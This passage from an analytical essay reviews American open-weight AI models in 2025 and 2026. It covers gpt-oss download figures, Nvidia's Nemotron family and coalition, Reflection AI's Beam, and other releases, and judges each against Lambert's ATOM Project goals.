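gpt-oss-120b has one of the highest scores Lambert and Brand report on the Relative Adoption Metric. It had 429,000 downloads after seven days, compared with about 22,400 for the tenth-ranked model, giving it a score of 19.19. The score fell to about 10 in the second week, as the first rush passed, but recovered to 20.31 after 180 days, when the model had 21.5 million downloads.

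By 23 May 2026, gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million downloads and gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million. Each was the most downloaded model in its size class. gpt-oss-120b had six times as many downloads as the runner-up in its class, an older model from the French company Mistral. People were also downloading gpt-oss-120b slightly faster than in its first six months.

These scores partly reflect weak competition. Few developers had released popular models between 100 and 250 billion parameters, and the tenth-ranked one had only 3.5 million downloads in May. The tenth-ranked model between 1 and 5 billion parameters had 39.4 million, so gpt-oss-120b would not have made the top ten in that size range.

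An American model could dominate its size class while China's overall lead grew because most downloads go to models below 10 billion parameters, and OpenAI released none of that size. One Qwen model with 2 billion parameters had 206.8 million downloads by May, almost twice as many as both gpt-oss models combined. The Qwen family had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone.

Lambert's prediction about researchers also held up reasonably well. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from over 40 percent when the project began to 69 percent in February 2026. Hobbyists and companies also make derivatives, so this share only roughly indicates what researchers use, but it shows no sign that gpt-oss displaced Qwen as the usual starting point for further training.

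OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. Its list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all closed, and no open-weight model. In August 2026 the company was still using gpt-oss-120b to measure the speed of its new chip, as it reported in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

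## Nvidia's Nemotron models and Reflection AI's plan for an open lab

OpenAI earns its money from closed models, and a good open model can take customers from them. Nvidia sells chips, and the startup Reflection AI has made open models its main product, so both have stronger commercial reasons to publish weights than OpenAI does. Nvidia helped fund Reflection's $2 billion round in October 2025, and in March 2026 Reflection joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that cooperate on open models. By October 2026 Nvidia held an $800 million stake in Reflection and was discussing a larger one or an outright purchase, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026).

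### Why a chip company gives models away

Anyone who runs an open model needs hardware, and Nvidia is the leading supplier. If the model is free, the user has more money for GPUs. The biggest closed developers also buy GPUs, but they process enough text to justify designing their own chips, as OpenAI has done. A hospital or startup that runs an open model can't do that. Nvidia therefore gains from a market with many model users and builders instead of a few very large ones.

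Lambert (2026) said in *Podcast #21* that Nvidia is trying to commoditize open models, or make them so cheap and common that the profit is in something else. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* describes the company's spending as a response to Chinese open models and a way to keep developers on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's choice of number format fits that description, since it trains its larger Nemotron models in NVFP4, a 4-bit format for its own Blackwell GPUs.

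Nvidia also presents its open models as good for the country. In October 2025, Catanzaro wrote in *NVIDIA Launches Open Models and Data to Accelerate AI Innovation* that they fuel American innovation, and that Nvidia had more than 650 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, including many for robotics and biology. In July 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft led a public call for open weights (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a statement hosted by Nvidia, argues, much as Lambert does, that startups and universities should be able to build on advanced models without training one from scratch. But it calls only for open weights, not for open training data.

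There is no direct evidence that the ATOM Project influenced any of this. Nvidia had published a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model in 2024, and its announcement of Nemotron 3 does not mention the project. The known connection is that Oleksii Kuchaiev, one of Nvidia's research directors, signed Lambert's appeal.

### Nemotron 3

Nvidia (2025) announced the Nemotron 3 family on 15 December 2025 in three sizes, all mixture-of-experts models. It released only the smallest that day and promised the other two for the first half of 2026.

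| Model | Announced size | Active parameters per token | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 30 billion | up to 3 billion | December 2025 |
| Super | about 100 billion | up to 10 billion | March 2026 |
| Ultra | about 500 billion | up to 50 billion | by October 2026 |

Super has about 120 billion parameters, or 128 billion by The Decoder's count, somewhat more than planned. Ultra was available by 5 October 2026, when Reflection compared its own model with it.

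The models also save computation by using Mamba layers in place of many of the usual Transformer layers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones. A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its work per token does not grow as the text gets longer. This matters for an AI agent that works through long documents or many steps. Nvidia reported that Nano produced up to four times as many tokens per second as its predecessor and needed up to 60 percent fewer tokens for reasoning.

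Along with Nano, Nvidia published three trillion tokens of new training data for both general training and the later stages. It also released NeMo Gym, a set of environments in which models can practice tasks, and NeMo RL, the software for training them there. Researchers who want to test new kinds of reinforcement learning can therefore start with the same tools as Nvidia's staff. OpenAI released nothing comparable alongside gpt-oss.

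### The $26 billion and the coalition

The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Nvidia would spend $26 billion on open models over five years, citing a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission and interviews executives gave to WIRED. AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* describes the sum as covering agreements to rent cloud computing through fiscal year 2031, for Nvidia's research and for DGX Cloud, a service Nvidia offers to customers. If that is correct, The Decoder's report overstates what the filing supports, because the filing sets no specific amount aside for open models.

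At $2 per GPU-hour, Lambert's 10,000 GPUs would cost about $175 million a year, or 3 percent of the agreements' peak of $6 billion a year.

Nvidia (2026) launched the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March 2026 with eight members:

- Black Forest Labs, which makes image models
- Cursor, a coding tool
- LangChain, which makes software for building agents
- Mistral AI
- Perplexity, a search company
- Reflection AI
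- Sarvam, an Indian AI company
- Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati

Nvidia's Kari Briski said that most organizations cannot afford to build a frontier model alone (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lambert had likewise warned against dividing computing power among many small projects. The coalition therefore has Mistral and Nvidia develop a shared base model on Nvidia's computers, while the other members contribute data, tests and specialist knowledge for the later stages, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*. Nvidia plans to publish the base model and use it for Nemotron 4.

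This is only partly an American project, since Mistral is French and Black Forest Labs is German. That hardly matters for Lambert's scientific argument, because researchers can study a Franco-American model as well as an American one. But it weakens the claim that the model would show what the United States can do by itself.

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced that the coalition's first result, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027, with members contributing data and expertise.

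### How Nemotron meets the tests

Super meets Lambert's lowered minimum of 100 billion parameters, and Ultra meets his original minimum of 200 billion. When Nvidia launched the family, it recommended sending the hardest tasks to the best closed models and using Nemotron to reduce the cost of the rest. In giving this advice, Nvidia was not claiming that Nemotron performed at the frontier. Ultra also does not seem to have been the leading American open model by the fall of 2026, since Lambert gave that place to a model from Thinking Machines.

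The Nemotron models span a wider range of sizes than OpenAI's, with Ultra about 17 times the size of Nano. But Nano, with 30 billion parameters, is no more suitable for an ordinary phone than gpt-oss-20b.

Nemotron's greatest strength is its openness, though Lambert remarked in October 2026 that Nvidia releases much but not all of the training data. That leaves researchers with some of the uncertainty they face with Qwen, and puts Nemotron between an open-weight model and a fully open one such as Olmo. Nvidia has also directly supported Ai2, Olmo's developer, by providing half of its award.

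Nvidia released Nano under its own license, which allows commercial use and modification. Because it is not a standard license, companies have to read it separately, so it meets the demand for permissive terms less well than Apache 2.0 does.

Nvidia has far more than 10,000 GPUs. It has not committed to publishing every model it trains, but its commercial interest in releasing open models has nearly the same effect as the standing instruction that Lambert wanted. That interest should last as long as Nvidia earns most of its money from hardware. The interest has limits, because Nvidia also sells to closed developers, who might not welcome a free model that beat theirs.

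Super came out within Lambert's deadline of February to August 2026, though without frontier performance.

Lambert and Brand counted 30.7 million Nemotron downloads between August 2025 and 27 March 2026, the most for any newer American developer. Ai2 had 14.8 million and IBM 8.6 million. Together, the newer developers had about 56 million, while Qwen gained more than 600 million from September 2025 to March 2026.

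Super did better against models of its own size. It scored 19.38 on the Relative Adoption Metric after 14 days and 10.96 after 60 days, when the Qwen3.5 model of almost the same size scored 6.71. Forlini (2026) reports in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that by October 2026 a Nemotron model was the most used American model on OpenRouter, ranking sixth overall, while gpt-oss ranked nineteenth.

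### Reflection's change of course

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two researchers from Google DeepMind, founded Reflection in early 2024. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo, the system that beat the world's best Go players. The company spent its first year building coding agents, programs that write and test software by themselves. It had raised $130 million by March 2025, at a valuation of about $545 million, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

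Seven months later, investors put $2 billion into Reflection at a valuation of $8 billion, almost fifteen times the earlier figure. The company now presented itself as America's open frontier lab and an answer to DeepSeek. It had about 60 employees and had not released an open model.

Laskin told TechCrunch at the time that Reflection would release its weights but keep most of its datasets and its full training process private. He argued that anyone can use and adapt weights, while only a handful of companies could use the rest. His argument holds for the software that runs thousands of GPUs, but less so for data, because a student with one GPU can search a dataset for test questions.

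Reflection expected to earn money from large companies that build products on its models and from governments that want AI under their own control. It has since made agreements with the US Departments of Energy and War, and plans a 250-megawatt data center in South Korea with the retailer Shinsegae. FutureSearch noted that such agreements were memoranda without published prices. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's annual revenue at the end of 2027 was $60 million, with a range of $5 million to $380 million.

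Reflection's costs are much larger. It raised roughly $2.5 billion more in March 2026, at a valuation of $25 billion before the new money, which brought its total funding to about $4.6 billion. In June it agreed to rent Nvidia GB300 GPUs at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center in a deal worth $6.3 billion, and in July it signed another for $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius. The SpaceX lease costs about $150 million a month, so the March round would cover less than 17 months. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice.

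Neither Forlini nor FutureSearch connects Reflection's new plan with the ATOM Project. Lambert first called his idea "American DeepSeek", but a startup looking for investors in 2025 had good reason to compare itself to DeepSeek whether or not its founders had read Lambert.

### Beam

Reflection previewed its first open model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). Reflection intends it as an everyday model for coding and agents.

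Its main selling point is that it finishes tasks in fewer tokens. A task's cost is the price per token times the number of tokens. In Marshall's example, fixing a bug costs 3 cents with a model that uses 30,000 tokens at $1 per million, and 2 cents with one that uses 10,000 tokens at $2 per million.

Reflection trained for this by rewarding Beam for completed tasks and penalizing unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou warned that a crude penalty teaches a model not to solve the task at all. A long failed attempt is penalized for its tokens and earns no reward, so giving up at once scores better on average until the model succeeds often enough. Reflection's remedy was to have Beam make more than 100 million attempts over four weeks on 10,500 GPUs. If the GPUs ran the whole time, the training took about 7 million GPU-hours, more than three times what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, and on newer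 chips.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis said early results put Beam among the most token-efficient open models at its level. Reflection had not set a price when it released the weights, so it is harder to say whether Beam is cheap. Reflection's published comparison of scores and token use left out DeepSeek, though Antonoglou said Beam compares well with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored close to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in July and replaced in August. FutureSearch reported that Beam scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index, which placed it tenth among open-weight models. The leader, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46. Beam therefore meets Lambert's requirement for size but not for performance. It is also a single model rather than a family, although Reflection reportedly plans a larger version for early 2027.

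The Apache 2.0 license is as permissive as Lambert wanted. Reflection also published its recipes for the later stages of training, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*. The recipes help others repeat what Reflection did to the base model, but do not reveal the base model's training data. Beam is more open than gpt-oss but less suitable than Olmo for the kind of research Lambert described.

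Reflection comes closest to the requirement for a laboratory with 10,000 GPUs and a duty to publish. It used slightly more than 10,000 GPUs in one training run, and publishing weights is its business. But publishing is a strategy rather than a duty, and the company or a new owner could change it. The talks with Nvidia were at an early stage in October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). One option was for Nvidia to hire the staff and take over the technology without buying the company, which could avoid a long review. Nvidia would probably keep publishing models, but the United States would have one fewer independent lab, and Lambert had wanted several that could learn from each other.

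Beam also came out about two months after the deadline. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11 percent chance of having the top open-weight model at some point before 2028. That seems reasonable for a company whose first model ranked tenth, especially since the lead changes every month or two and Reflection would need to hold it only briefly.

### American open models in December 2026

By then, American companies other than Reflection and Nvidia were also releasing large open models. Arcee, which Lambert now advises, had released Trinity-Large-Thinking under Apache 2.0. According to Data Phoenix, an earlier preview became the most used open model in the United States for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Several bigger models followed in the second half of the year.

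| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters (active) | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | July 2026 | 975 billion (41 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 | 816 billion (42 billion) | Meta's own, with conditions |
| Beam | Reflection | October 2026 | 501 billion (23 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | about 1 trillion | Revenue sharing |

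Inkling is open in the same limited way as gpt-oss. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in its documentation of the 45 trillion tokens of training data. Thinking Machines trained the model from scratch, but some of its data came from existing open models, including China's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Mowshowitz had worried that Chinese companies would learn from the output of American open models. By 2026 an American company was also learning from the output of a Chinese one, which supports Lambert's view that Chinese releases can help American developers.

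The day before Beam's weights came out, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model. But by the two companies' own scores, both models were behind the best Chinese ones on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work on the command line. Products built on Meta's model must display its name, and companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement to sell access to it.

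Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, narrowed the gap with Chinese open models. Lambert put its score on the Artificial Analysis index at about 38, compared with the low 40s for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger Chinese model, and perhaps the low 30s for GLM-5.3. He called it the best position an American open-weight model had been in for a while. The previous American leader, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small from November, was at about the level of GLM-5.3. If the 46 that FutureSearch reported for MiMo-V2.6-Pro comes from the same version of the index, Ergo was about eight points behind the best Chinese open model.

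Ergo surprised Lambert and his co-host, Florian Brand, because Amazon had closed its lab for advanced AI in July. Lambert thinks Amazon's motive resembles Nvidia's, since Amazon also makes chips and rents out computing power. He also said Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers want a good open model and worry about depending on China. The chief executive's remark is some evidence for the demand Lambert had described in 2025.

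The strongest American model comes with a more restrictive license than the weaker Beam. Under Apache 2.0, any cloud company can sell access to Beam without paying Reflection, while a revenue-sharing license lets Amazon earn money from other companies' sales. Brand said such licenses are becoming more common. Lambert wants to know whether these licenses make money for the labs, because he thinks that could decide whether the new American releases continue.
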